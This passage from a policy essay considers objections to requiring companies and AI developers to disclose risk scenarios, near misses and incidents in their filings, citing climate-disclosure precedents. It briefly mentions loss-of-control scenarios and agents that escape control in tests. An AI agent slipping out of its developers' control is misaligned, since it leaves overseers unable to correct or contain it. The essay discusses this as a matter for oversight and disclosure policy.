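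### Would they help rivals or attackers?

A supplier that knew the retailer would run out of money after 39 days could demand a higher price when renewing its contract, and a criminal could demand a larger ransom. Rounding the figures or leaving out suppliers' names would reduce these dangers, but investors would learn less.

The concern about rivals is weaker if every large company must publish the same information, because each also learns about the others. Disclosure to rivals may even be useful. A retailer that sees a competitor survive for 200 days in the same scenario may ask why it can't do the same, just as managers compared their sites' emissions with those of competitors. A developer's near misses are more sensitive because a detailed account could show others how to repeat an attack. The public version could give the number and severity of near misses, with the methods disclosed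 only to the regulator.

### Would they divert attention from present harms?

In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) would limit filings to AI's commercial risks and leave out runaway superintelligence. This would keep filings close to facts that courts and investors know how to judge.

Their proposal overlaps with scenario disclosure more than this suggests, because it covers the loss of another company's AI model. In the loss of control scenario, an AI-dependent company considers that same event before it happens. The main disagreement is about developers, where the attack on Hugging Face gives investors a reason to ask about a worse case.

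Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, objects on more political grounds. He argues that AI executives promoted fears of extinction in 2023, when European lawmakers were concerned with discrimination, deepfakes and other existing problems. In his account, this made current harms seem small and presented the companies as the only ones able to control their technology. He offers no direct evidence of the executives' motives, and suggests they probably noticed that the message worked and kept using it. AlgorithmWatch, which published his article, also points to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to safety research focused on alignment, though this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms.

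Company filings show little sign that long-horizon risks divert attention from current harms. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 169 incidents that harmed society broadly, for example through disinformation, surveillance or damage to the news media. In 98% of them, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings from those years also contained almost nothing about distant catastrophes, so long-horizon risks can't have crowded these harms out. Companies more likely left the harms out because they cost the companies little.

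If a law required developers to disclose only distant scenarios, a developer could appear responsible while saying nothing about the people its products harm today. Publishing present incidents in the same document would make that harder. It would also help readers judge the scenarios, because a developer that often loses control of its agents in tests deserves less trust when it describes a future accident as manageable.

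### Could disclosure take the place of regulation?

Armour and colleagues describe climate disclosure as a second-best policy, useful because governments will not tax emissions heavily enough. They also recall that ExxonMobil lobbyists, filmed in secret, admitted to supporting a carbon tax as a public relations ploy to delay measures more likely to become law. An AI developer could similarly support a disclosure rule, then argue that lawmakers should wait several years for the results before considering liability or safety standards.

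This danger is real, but its size is hard to estimate because no one can observe which climate laws governments would have passed without disclosure. Disclosure can also make regulation easier. Lawmakers are more likely to act on near misses they know about, and a regulator can set better insurance requirements if it knows how much developers could pay.

The two policies also work better together. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that public authorities should fine companies for harming outsiders, because a harm that costs the company money becomes material to investors and should then appear in its filings.
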